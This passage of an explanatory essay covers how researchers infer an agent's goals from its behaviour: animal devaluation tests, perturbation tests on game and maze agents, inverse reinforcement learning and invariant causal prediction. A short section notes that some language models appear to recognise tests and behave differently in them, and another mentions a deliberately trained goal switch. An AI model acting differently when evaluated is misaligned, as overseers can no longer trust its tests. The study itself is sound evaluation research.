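where V is the number of presses on the lever whose reward the rat still wants and D the number on the other. A rat that presses 60 times on the first and 20 on the second scores 0.5, and one that presses both equally scores 0. A general loss of hunger would reduce both kinds of pressing, so it would not by itself produce a positive score.

Longer training seems to make pressing habitual, much as it makes rats in the maze rely on the turn. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering this and cites many replications. But training alone doesn't always have this effect. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* tested 44 rats that pressed for alcohol, after 50 sessions and again after at least 100. Both times, they pressed less if they had just had access to alcohol. With more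 training, some rats became less sensitive to the alcohol's value and others became more sensitive. Faster pressing earned these rats proportionally more alcohol, and reward schedules like this tend to keep behaviour sensitive to its outcome.

Some philosophers would say that a habit does have a target. *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* (Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science) argues that a habit forms because the action brought about rewarding outcomes, and that habits exist in order to keep bringing them about. On this view, the rat's habitual press is still directed at food, even when the rat would no longer eat it. This is consistent with every result above, because the view concerns what counts as a target, as does part of the dispute over the frog that snaps at pellets.

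### Ruling out other explanations

A fair test changes one relevant feature and keeps the rest the same. A rat could find its way through the maze by smell, so the protocol in *Apparatus design and behavioural testing protocol* uses identical arms and removes odours with ethanol before the test. The landmarks stay in place, and so does the experimenter, because the rat could use the experimenter as a landmark too.

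A test is also clearer if the two goals predict opposite behaviour. A rat merely confused by a new starting point should enter each arm about equally often, so confusion is unlikely to look like a preference. The lever test lacks this protection, because one of its two predictions is that nothing will change. A rat may keep pressing out of habit, or because the experimenter failed to make the food less attractive. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to their food pressed the lever as often as other rats but visited the food tray less. The aversion had evidently worked, but the pressing did not depend on it. Animals may also need to taste a food after their needs change before the change affects their behaviour. Rats that learned to press for a new food while full pressed no faster when later tested hungry, unless they had already eaten that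 food while hungry.

Any change in a test is also new to the animal or infant, and novelty alone can alter behaviour. Woodward's test events each contained something new, either the toy in the hand or the path of the reach, so novelty alone would not have favoured either event. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), every mouse took the lever test twice, once after filling up on the flavour it had worked for and once after filling up on a different flavour. The experimenters varied the order and checked that the mice had consumed similar amounts each time. After limited training, the mice pressed less when they had just had the flavour they worked for, which neither fullness nor an unfamiliar routine could explain.

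Withholding the reward prevents the animal from learning something new during the test. When the rats in the amphetamine study later received the spoiled food for pressing, those without a further drug soon pressed less, so a test that delivered food would have made their habit look like the pursuit of an outcome. This is less of a problem in the maze, because the rat has already chosen an arm by the time it eats. *Melamine disrupts spatial reversal learning and learning strategy* rewarded rats whichever arm they entered, which could have affected their next choice but not the one they had just made. Withholding food also makes an animal gradually stop pressing, so lever tests are short and experimenters compare animals that are all going unrewarded.

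## What a perturbation test has to assume

Moving the coin in CoinRun, starting a rat from the opposite arm and swapping an actor's toys all rely on the same argument. For a game agent whose goal may be A (get the coin) or B (reach the end of the level), it goes like this:

1. In the test level, A and B predict different behaviour.
2. The agent has the same goal in the test level as it had before.
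3. It is still competent there, and it perceives the change.
4. Nothing else that matters has changed.
5. It behaves as B predicts.
6. Therefore, its goal was B rather than A.

Only the fifth line reports something the experimenter sees. Someone who still thinks the agent wants coins can blame any of the lines above it. The physicist Pierre Duhem thought all experiments in physics had this weakness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains. A hypothesis makes predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

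When a prediction fails, it can be right to blame an assumption rather than the theory. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. They tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the extra planet they proposed didn't exist. If an agent runs past the coin and we blame an assumption of the test, that explanation also needs to be checked separately.

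### Could the agent have got the coin?

How an agent with a given goal behaves depends on what it can do. If the coin sits on a ledge too high to reach, an agent that wants it may run on to the end of the level anyway, and then the level doesn't separate the goals. Testing a second agent that is known to pursue coins can show whether the coin is reachable. Training with the coin in scattered places can produce such an agent. If that agent collects the coin and the agent under study runs past it, the height of the ledge doesn't explain the difference.

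A harder case is an agent that wants coins but doesn't recognise this one. In training it only saw a coin beside the end wall, so it may have learned to detect the two together. This consistent failure differs from having the goal "get coins that are next to walls", even though the behaviour is the same, because the two need different remedies. Teaching the agent to recognise coins anywhere would correct the failure, but it wouldn't change what an agent does if it only wants coins next to walls.

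An experimenter can also leave the coin in its usual surroundings. Suppose two paths lead to the last column, and the coin lies at the end of the longer one. An agent that wants to reach the end takes the shorter path, while one that wants the coin takes the longer path, even if it only recognises coins beside the end wall.

The same difficulty arises whenever an agent acts sensibly on a false picture of its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore compares an agent's behaviour with its internal beliefs as well as with the facts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tries to avoid the need to know those beliefs. Its test guarantees an outcome whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent behaves differently. If so, the agent counts as having intended that outcome. For example, a person who crosses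 a room to switch on a light would stay seated if the light were already on. But the test still assumes that the agent adapts to the change, and the paper acknowledges that its definition may attribute intentions to a very wide range of systems.

### Could its goal have changed?

An agent that learns may acquire a new goal during the test. Suppose it runs toward the end of the first few test levels, bumps into a coin on the way, gets a reward and goes for coins from then on. Its later runs then reflect what it learned during the test. Experimenters who work with animals withhold the reward and keep the test short. With software, experimenters can also switch off learning and start every run from the same saved copy, so that nothing carries over from one run to the next.

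Some agents don't have one goal to carry over. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in or near the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023) studied one of these agents in about 5,000 new mazes where it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so a test in a single maze could have supported either goal. The best reply is to attribute a conditional goal to the agent, such as "the cheese if it is close, otherwise the corner", and to test for it in many mazes. The second premise then has to hold only for situations of the same kind.

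Conditional goals lead to a more general objection. In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman discussed the invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green if someone examines them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. All emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support the prediction that emeralds examined after that date will be blue. Similarly, the goal "reach the end, except under a purple sky, and then get the coin" fits every test under any other sky. Testing under a purple sky could eliminate this goal, but there is a similar one for every untested condition.

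Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have relied on it in more past predictions. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, appeals instead to the complexity of a model's assumptions. Norton, in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, argues that the riddle depends on a perfect symmetry between "green" and "grue", so that any evidence for one counts equally for the other, and that this symmetry exists only in contrived circumstances.

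With trained agents, there is usually a practical reason to doubt the symmetry. An agent that switches goals under a purple sky needs some mechanism that detects the colour and changes what it pursues. If no training level had a purple sky, training would not have selected for that mechanism, though it could have produced it by accident. This reply is much weaker if someone may have trained the switch deliberately.

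### Could it be reacting to the test?

Moving the coin makes a level look unfamiliar, and the agent may be reacting to that. A control level with an equally unfamiliar change that doesn't separate the goals can help, such as one with new background art and the coin still at the end. If the agent plays normally there, unfamiliarity alone probably isn't why it ran past the coin.

Control levels don't help with a system that recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because it may recognise the controls too. The philosopher Andre Kukla described a general recipe for rival explanations of this kind. For any theory, one can propose that the world behaves as the theory says when someone is observing it and differently when nobody is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that such rivals are just Descartes' evil demon in another form. Philip Kitcher's answer to merely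 possible rivals was "give us a rival explanation, and we'll consider whether it is sufficiently serious".

That seems enough for a thermostat or a maze-running network, since neither has any evident way to tell a test from ordinary use. It isn't enough for language models, because some of them show signs of recognising tests. Experimenters have to make the test look like ordinary use and check that the model can't tell the difference.

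### Could it be some other goal?

Even if the first five lines are all true, they only rule out A. To conclude that the goal was B, one also has to assume that it was either A or B. Duhem raised the same objection to experiments on light. Showing that light is not a stream of particles would not prove that it is a wave, because it might be something nobody has thought of.

In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an online post about their work on the maze agent, the researchers admit that they expected a cheese goal and a corner goal and wrote off mazes that didn't fit as "exceptions". They later decided that the agent's goals were richer than those two. In some mazes it went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

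The number of tests also limits how many candidate goals they can separate. A test with two possible results divides the candidates into two groups, so k tests can separate at most 2^k of them. Three tests can separate up to eight candidates and ten can separate up to 1,024, if no agent ever makes a mistake. Choosing each test based on the previous result doesn't raise this limit.

A test is more useful when some possible combinations of results fit none of the candidate goals. Levels B and C in the first section allow four combinations, and the three listed goals account for only three. In the fourth, the agent climbs to the coin in level B and then stays at the block in level C. Such an agent might want coins but be unwilling to move left.

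### How much one run is worth

Experimenters are rarely certain of all these premises, so it helps to put the argument in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule,

*odds of B against A after the test = odds before × P(result | B) / P(result | A)*,

where P(result | B) is the probability of the observed result if the goal is B. Suppose A and B are equally likely beforehand. An agent that wants to reach the end does so in 95% of test levels, while an agent that wants the coin blunders to the end in 10%. If the agent goes to the end once, the odds are 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5 to 1, in favour of B, which is a probability of about 90%. In a harder level, where agents that want the coin end up at the end 40% of the time, the odds would be only about 2.4 to 1.

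A tester can estimate these probabilities by simulating an agent with each goal and counting how often it produces the result. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* calls this approach inverse planning, and notes that even one action can change an observer's estimate. The simulated agent should make realistic mistakes. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model agents that plan a little, act and then plan again, so they sometimes fail or have to turn back. Their method can infer a goal from a failed attempt. If an agent climbs toward the coin and falls into a pit, it achieves neither goal, but the climb is still evidence that it wants the coin.

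If the mistakes in different runs were independent, three runs in which the agent goes to the end would give odds of 9.5³, or about 857 to 1, in favour of goal B. But the same mistake may recur in every run. Suppose there is an 8% chance that an agent that wants coins cannot recognise one away from the end wall. It would then go to the end 95% of the time, as an agent with goal B does. If an agent that recognises the coin goes to the end by mistake only 2.6% of the time, the overall rate for agents that want coins is still 10%. Three runs to the end now give odds of about 12.5 to 1, and a thousand more would not improve them.

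A different kind of test, using the level with two paths, would help more because the coin there is beside the end wall, where even this agent can recognise it. If the 95% and 10% figures also apply to taking the shorter path in that level, one run in which the agent takes it would raise the odds from 12.5:1 to about 119:1.

High odds of B over A don't guarantee that B is probable if there is a third candidate. Suppose A and B each start at 45%, and "keep moving right" starts at 10% and, like B, leads to the end 95% of the time. After one run to the end, A falls to about 8%, B rises to 75%, and "keep moving right" rises to 17%. The run doesn't help distinguish B from "keep moving right".

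### Detours and prices

A choice between two things at equal distances shows which one an agent prefers, but an observer might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't want the other at all. A graded test varies how much effort each one takes to get. Suppose an agent will go up to 12 steps out of its way for a coin and up to 24 for a key. If every step takes the same effort, the agent values the key about twice as much as the coin.

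Researchers use the same method to find out what animals want. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough tested what mink on fur farms lack. According to Science News' *Consumer survey*, they gave each of 16 mink an ordinary cage with seven extra chambers, including one with a pool of water and one with a different novelty every day, such as a traffic cone. To enter a chamber, a mink had to push open a door, which the researchers weighted with anything from nothing to about 2,000 grams, more than an average mink weighs.

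*Using economic techniques*, which describes the mink research, lists several ways to measure how much an animal wants something. The reservation price is the most effort the animal will make to get it. Consumer surplus is the area under the demand curve, which plots use against the effort required. Price elasticity is how strongly use falls as the required effort rises. *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, a study of mice, explains that use falls little for necessities and a lot for luxuries. The pool ranked first on all three measures. Over the whole experiment, the mink pushed 17% more weight for it than for their second choice.

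The effort an animal makes to enter a chamber doesn't by itself show what it wants there. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* reports that the tests included an empty compartment, which is useful because a mink might push a door just to explore. A mink might also want the pool for swimming or for cooling off, and finding out which would take another test, perhaps with a pool too shallow to swim in.

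Effort can also separate goals that an agent achieves equally often. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed infants an agent that reached two goals equally often but worked harder for one. The infants expected the agent to prefer that goal, whether the extra effort came from a higher barrier, a wider gap or a steeper slope.

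The maze agent's choices also depended on distance. Peli and Alex, two of the researchers, found that it was more likely to get the cheese when the cheese was fewer steps away and when the cheese was closer to the corner in a straight line. The effects were fairly smooth, with no threshold. Together with the straight-line distance from the agent to the cheese, these two measures predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would get the cheese.

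Fixed goals could have a similar effect, so this doesn't establish that the agent's goals change with the situation. If the agent assigned fixed values to the cheese and the corner and discounted later rewards, it would also favour nearby cheese, and only the number of steps should matter. In random mazes, the number of steps to the cheese tends to increase with the straight-line distance to it, so Peli and Alex edited some mazes by hand to add steps without changing any straight-line distance. The agent became less likely to head for the cheese, as discounting predicts. But the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner also seemed to matter, which simple discounting can't explain.

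The evidence was weaker for a separate effect of the straight-line distance from the agent to the cheese. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this measure out did not make the predictions worse. Peli and Alex also described a more elaborate discounting agent that might explain the stronger effects. It gains value on every turn from being near the corner and doesn't account for the game ending when it reaches the cheese. They doubted it would fit the data in detail, but thought it was worth testing properly.

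They also noted that choices at a single fork can't show whether an agent's priorities change as it moves or follow one complicated but fixed rule. Formal results establish further limits on what choices can reveal, even with unlimited data.

A perturbation test can rule out listed candidate goals under stated assumptions. If an agent runs past the coin, we can conclude that it wasn't pursuing the coin in levels like that one, provided it could recognise and reach the coin, hadn't changed its goal and wasn't reacting to the test itself. Its goal could still be "reach the end" or any other goal that would produce the same run.

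## What choices reveal about rewards and beliefs

Perturbation tests usually start from a short list of candidate goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning considers every possible reward function and looks for those that would explain an agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for a good policy. In the inverse problem, the observer knows the policy and the environment and tries to find the reward function.

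Ng and Russell (2000) developed some of the earliest methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They noted that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal, and proposed choosing one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. The agent's actual reward function may still be a different member of the set.

An observer who only wants to copy the agent can use any reward function that fits its behaviour. Which one is correct matters when circumstances change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so patterns fitted to their old behaviour no longer hold. To predict choices in a new setting, one needs to know the rewards behind them.

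### Why one environment isn't enough

Suppose we know what a mink does in every situation it meets, and assume it always acts optimally. As in the first section, we still can't rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere, or tell the true one from one with every reward doubled. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step also makes no difference, as long as the mink can't change the length of the run.

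Potential shaping is a less obvious change that also preserves the optimal policies. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state s, called its potential, and let

*R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*.

For example, suppose the mink has a nest and a pool, and at each step it either stays where it is or crosses to the other. Under R it earns 1 for every step that ends in the pool. Take γ = 0.9, Φ(nest) = 10 and Φ(pool) = 0. Then the rewards are:

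| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the nest | 0 | −1 |
| Nest to pool | 1 | −9 |
| Stay in the pool | 1 | 1 |
| Pool to nest | 0 | 9 |

Both R and R′ imply that the mink should go to the pool and stay there, although R describes a mink that likes water and R′ seems to describe one that loves going home and hates leaving. Starting in the pool, staying forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Under R′, a single trip home earns 9 at once, loses 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 on the return, and then earns 8.1 from later steps in the pool, for a total of 9. Going home for good earns 9 and then loses 9 by staying there, for a total of 0. Under R, the same three plans also score 10, 9 and 0.

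The extra terms cancel because each step adds the potential of the state it reaches and the next step subtracts it. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so every plan that starts in the nest scores exactly 10 less under R′ than under R. In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, provided that γ stays the same.

### Letting the experimenter choose the environments

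Many of these reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment but to different behaviour in others. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) therefore lets the experimenter choose a series of environments and watch what the agent does in each. It assumes that the reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. This excludes R′, which gives the agent 1 for arriving in the pool if it was already there, but −9 if it came from the nest.

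If the experimenter can make any action lead to any state with any probability, this procedure recovers the rewards:

1. Pair up the states. In each pair, let the agent choose between staying where it is and moving to the other state. Pair up the winners and repeat until only the best state is left, then find the worst state in a similar way.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there forever and a gamble, which sends the agent to the worst state forever with probability α and otherwise to the best.
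3. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at α = 0.7, the state's reward lies 30% of the way from the worst to the best.

With 100 states and a precision of 1%, this takes about 20 environments. That is enough because the experimenter sees the agent's choice in every state, so one environment works as up to 100 tests. If each environment gave only one of two possible results, 20 could not separate so many candidates.

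No experiment can determine the scale or zero point of an agent's rewards. An agent that assigns 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four states behaves exactly like one that assigns 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare this to measuring the same reward in dollars or cents, and don't count it as a real difference between agents. The zero reward function is also consistent with the results of every experiment, though an agent that cared about nothing would be unlikely to choose consistently through 20 environments.

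Real experimenters have less power over the environment. In their simulations, Amin and Singh could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square was worth 10 to the agent and five others were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts to infer the rewards was typically off by more than 5 for some square. They therefore propose choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. This method needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as many reward functions.

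### When two environments are enough

Amin and Singh's agent never makes mistakes, but mistakes can show how strongly an agent prefers one action to another. Cao and colleagues study an entropy-regularized agent, which gets a bonus, weighted by a number λ, for varying its actions. It takes every action some of the time, and better actions exponentially more often.

With reward function R and λ = 1, the mink would choose the pool 73% of the time from either place. If every reward were twice as large, it would choose the pool 88% of the time. The observer can therefore recover the scale of the rewards, but only if they know λ, because doubling λ as well would bring the figure back to 73%.

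Even with this extra information, a single environment leaves one free number for each state. The mink has four rewards to infer, one for each action in each place, but its behaviour provides only two independent probabilities. In general, the observer can pick any values v(s) for the states, and exactly one reward function then fits both those values and the policy π:

*f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)*,

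where T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all the states s′.

One permissible choice is to give every state the same value. The reward for an action then depends only on how often the agent takes it, and the agent has no reason to prefer one future to another. So if an agent keeps running right toward a coin, an observer could always say that it just likes running right.

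Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment removes this freedom, up to a constant added to every reward, if the pair is "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

*w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) w₂(s′)*

can hold for every state and action only if w₁ or w₂ is the same in all states. The subscripts refer to the two environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the same reward function into the same new one, the two environments cannot identify it.

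Changing the discount factor is enough to separate R from R′ in the mink's case. With γ = 0.5, a mink that has R still stays in the pool, where it can earn 2 in total. Under R′, going home permanently would now earn 9 and then lose only 1, so a mink with R′ would leave. An experimenter can't easily make a mink less patient, but ending each run at random has the same effect on an animal that has learned about the risk.

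Changing what the actions do can also be enough to separate R from R′, but that depends on what the rewards are for. Cao and colleagues attach them to a state and an action, whatever happens next. R then rewards the mink in the nest for pushing the door to the pool, and R′ penalises it. If the door jams, a mink with R should keep pushing from the nest, while one with R′ should push from the pool. But if the rewards are for crossing, pushing a jammed door is pointless for both minks, so the change doesn't separate them.

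Small changes often aren't enough in a large environment. In a grid of 100 squares with four moves, changing what the moves do in one square adds only four equations for 100 unknown values. Even when the condition holds, nearly identical environments can give unreliable answers. Discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91 separate the mink's rewards in principle, but a small error in measuring its behaviour could greatly change the result.

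A deadline can help an observer tell rewards apart, just as a second environment can. On its last step, a mink with R′ would leave the pool to collect 9, because it would never incur the penalty for the journey back. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can identify an agent's rewards up to a constant by watching it as its deadline approaches, if the rewards don't change over time and the observer knows what the final state is worth. The agent must also be able to reach every state, and its possible courses of action must differ enough in where they lead it to spend its time.

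### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that people rarely need to know the exact reward function. Ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result for the purpose at hand. R and R′ are interchangeable for planning well on the mink's behalf as long as γ stays at 0.9, but not for predicting what an impatient mink would do.

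Another ambiguity about rewards becomes harmful when the odds change. Suppose a jump lands on a coin half the time and in a pit otherwise. One reward function gives 2 for the coin and 0 for the pit, and another gives 1 for either. The jump is worth 1 on average under both, so no choice in this environment separates them. With a better run-up, the jump might always reach the coin, making it worth 2 under the first function but still only 1 under the second. An agent offered a safe alternative worth 1.5 would then jump under the first function but not under the second.

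Better algorithms can't remove this kind of ambiguity. If two reward functions lead to the same policy, anything an algorithm calculates from that policy will be the same for both. The observer needs different data or an extra assumption.

### When the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans

All these methods assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into behaviour, whether perfectly or with a particular pattern of mistakes. People's mistakes are harder to model than this. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be a good player who is losing on purpose.

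Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a planner. The observer has to infer the planner and the reward function together, and many pairs produce the same policy:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does what the agent did, whatever the rewards | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the agent did, 0 for anything else |
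| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the agent did, 0 for anything else |
| The true planner, but working against its rewards | The true reward function with every sign reversed |

Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help identify its reward function, because the planner can be whatever reproduces the agent's behaviour there too. The consequences could be severe for a machine that is supposed to help the agent, because whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

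Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the first three pairs in the table, so these are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The reversed pair is about as simple as the true one, because it only adds two minus signs.

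A sensible account of a person is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, since it has to include the size of every bias. For example, seeing an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that one could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. They rely on a "reasonable" language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

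The argument also concerns explanation more than prediction. In this argument, the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so the rival pairs all predict the same behaviour. They differ in what would count as helping the agent. We could predict every move the losing chess player makes and still not know whether lessons would help, because we wouldn't know whether the player wants to win.

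A degenerate pair such as "does what it did, for no reward" could predict an agent's behaviour in new situations as well as a sensible pair does. The program that computes the policy could contain a sensible planner and a sensible reward function, yet under the degenerate pair that same program would count as the behaviour of an agent that doesn't care. An observer would have to look inside the system, or know how it came about, to object to that description.

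We often know how an agent was trained. If training rewarded it for getting coins, the reversed pair requires that training produced an agent that hates coins and reliably does what it likes least. This is possible, but we would need a reason to believe it. This argument is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion because it relies on knowledge of the training as well as behaviour.

They don't think the problem is hopeless for people either. People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes, so they must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. Researchers could look for the weakest assumptions that would be enough. Some have already inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method, which can infer a goal from a failed attempt, also depends on a model of how the agent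 plans.

### When the observer doesn't know what the agent believes

Even if we know what an agent wants and that it plans well, we may not be able to predict its choices in a new situation, because they also depend on what it expects to happen there. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an agent's past behaviour reveals about those expectations. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model, made up of variables and rules for how each depends on others, and that it picks the decision with the best expected result in that model. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where it trained.

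In the main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease. The patient's blood pressure, written as 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. Patients fall into five equally common types, but neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type.

The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table gives two possible world models. They agree about every patient in training but disagree about some of the patients on the second drug:

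| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Treatments that work in training | With pressure fixed at 1, first model | With pressure fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | 1 only | neither | 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | 1 only | 0 only |

In training, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Among patients whose blood pressure is already 1, treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. An observer might therefore expect the AI to choose treatment 1 for patients on the second drug.

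When the drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at 1, the first model gives success rates of 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1, so an AI with that model would choose treatment 1. The second model gives 80% for treatment 0 and 40% for treatment 1, so an AI with that model would choose treatment 0. The two AIs would have behaved identically in training and been right about everything that happened there. They disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never 1 in training.

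Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two treatments to choose from, the definitions are equivalent.

Their first theorem covers interventions that fix a variable at a known value. It states that an observer can rule out a decision if and only if some other decision's worst case is better than its best case, across all the world models that fit the training data. When no decision can be ruled out this way, there are always two models that fit the data equally well but lead to different choices.

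In the medical example, 40% of patients had a blood pressure of 1 in training, and treatment 1 worked for all of them. In the worst case, it would work for nobody else once the drug fixed their pressure, so its success rate would be 40%. Treatment 0 worked for half of those patients, or 20% of the total. In the best case, it would also work for the remaining 60%, so its success rate would be 80%. Treatment 1 could therefore be up to 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0, as it is in the second model. By the same reasoning, it could be up to 80 points better, so neither treatment can be ruled out.

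More relevant experience would make the AI predictable. If more than two thirds of the training patients had a pressure of 1, and the success rates at that pressure stayed the same, the worst case for treatment 1 would be better than the best case for treatment 0. Training in several environments can also narrow the range, especially if some of them include part of the intervention.

These are limits on certainty, and they treat every world model that fits the data as possible. A doctor might think it very unlikely that treatment 0 would cure every patient whose blood pressure had changed, and could then make a confident prediction where the theorem rules nothing out. The limits also apply to an observer who has seen the agent only in its training environments. If it is safe, one can give the AI simulated patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it chooses.

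Knowing less about the change makes the AI's decisions much harder to predict. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something will affect blood pressure but nobody specifies how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the AI did in training. Knowing the new distribution of blood pressures helps, but it isn't always enough to rule out a decision. In their example, the AI moves to a group of older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1, and the observer still can't rule out either treatment.

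The paper also covers cases where its main assumptions are only roughly true. If the AI's predictions about training may be off by a total of 10 percentage points, Treatment 1 could be up to 55 points worse in the AI's view, instead of 40. If the AI only notices large differences between treatments, the observer needs a correspondingly larger gap between the worst and best cases to rule anything out.

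The AI may also have a proxy goal, such as its own notion of a patient's health instead of the outcome that doctors measure. Suppose the proxy is good in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good. Treatment 1 could then be up to 64 points worse by the AI's standard. If we know nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured outcome, behaviour in training places no limit on what the AI might prefer in the new situation.

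Knowledge of causes can reduce this uncertainty. In a variant of the medical example, the observer knows that once another variable is taken into account, nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and the outcome. If the AI knows this too, its beliefs about patients whose pressure is naturally 1 must carry over to similar patients whose pressure the drug has changed, which narrows the range of choices it might make. Relations that stay the same across environments are one source of such knowledge.

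## Finding causes by what stays the same across environments

Invariant causal prediction is a statistical method for finding the causes of an outcome by comparing data from several environments. It relies on the idea that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, while its relations to other variables may change. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) traces this idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, used it in reverse, looking for variables whose relation to the outcome stays the same in order to infer its causes.

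Call the outcome Y and the set of its direct causes S\*. The method assumes that in every environment

*Y = g(X_S\*, ε)*,

where X_S\* stands for the values of the direct causes and ε for random noise that is independent of them. The function g and the distribution of the noise are the same in all environments. An environment may change anything else, including the causes, as long as it doesn't intervene on Y itself. Researchers don't need to know what each environment changed.

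### Testing every set of candidates

The method has three steps:

1. List every possible set of the candidate variables, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether Y depends on its members in the same way in all environments.
3. Report the variables that appear in every set that passes.

Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The faster one fits a single linear regression to all the data, then checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in every environment.

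If each test wrongly rejects a set that should pass with probability at most α, then

*P(every reported variable is a direct cause) ≥ 1 − α*.

The true set S\* is one of the sets tested, and it passes with probability at least 1 − α. The method reports only variables that appear in every passing set, so when S\* passes, every reported variable belongs to S\*. With α = 5%, the method reports a false cause at most 5% of the time. Running thousands of tests doesn't weaken this, because the guarantee depends only on the test of S\*. If other sets pass by mistake, they can only remove variables from the answer.

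The guarantee doesn't cover how many of the causes the method finds. Peters and colleagues compared it with several alternatives in 100 simulated settings. The method kept its rate of false reports at or below 5%, while every alternative reached 40% or more in some settings. But it was best at finding the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, and a method that relies on noise not being normally distributed was best in 54.

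### A worked example

Suppose X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2:

*Y = X1 + noise* and *X2 = Y + noise*,

where both noise terms have variance 1 and all the averages are zero. X1 has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. With unlimited data, the four possible sets give these results:

| Set | Best prediction of Y, first environment | Best prediction of Y, second environment | Variance of the error | Result |
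|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 2, then 5 | fails |
| X1 | X1 | X1 | 1 in both | passes |
| X2 | 2/3 × X2 | 5/6 × X2 | 2/3, then 5/6 | fails |
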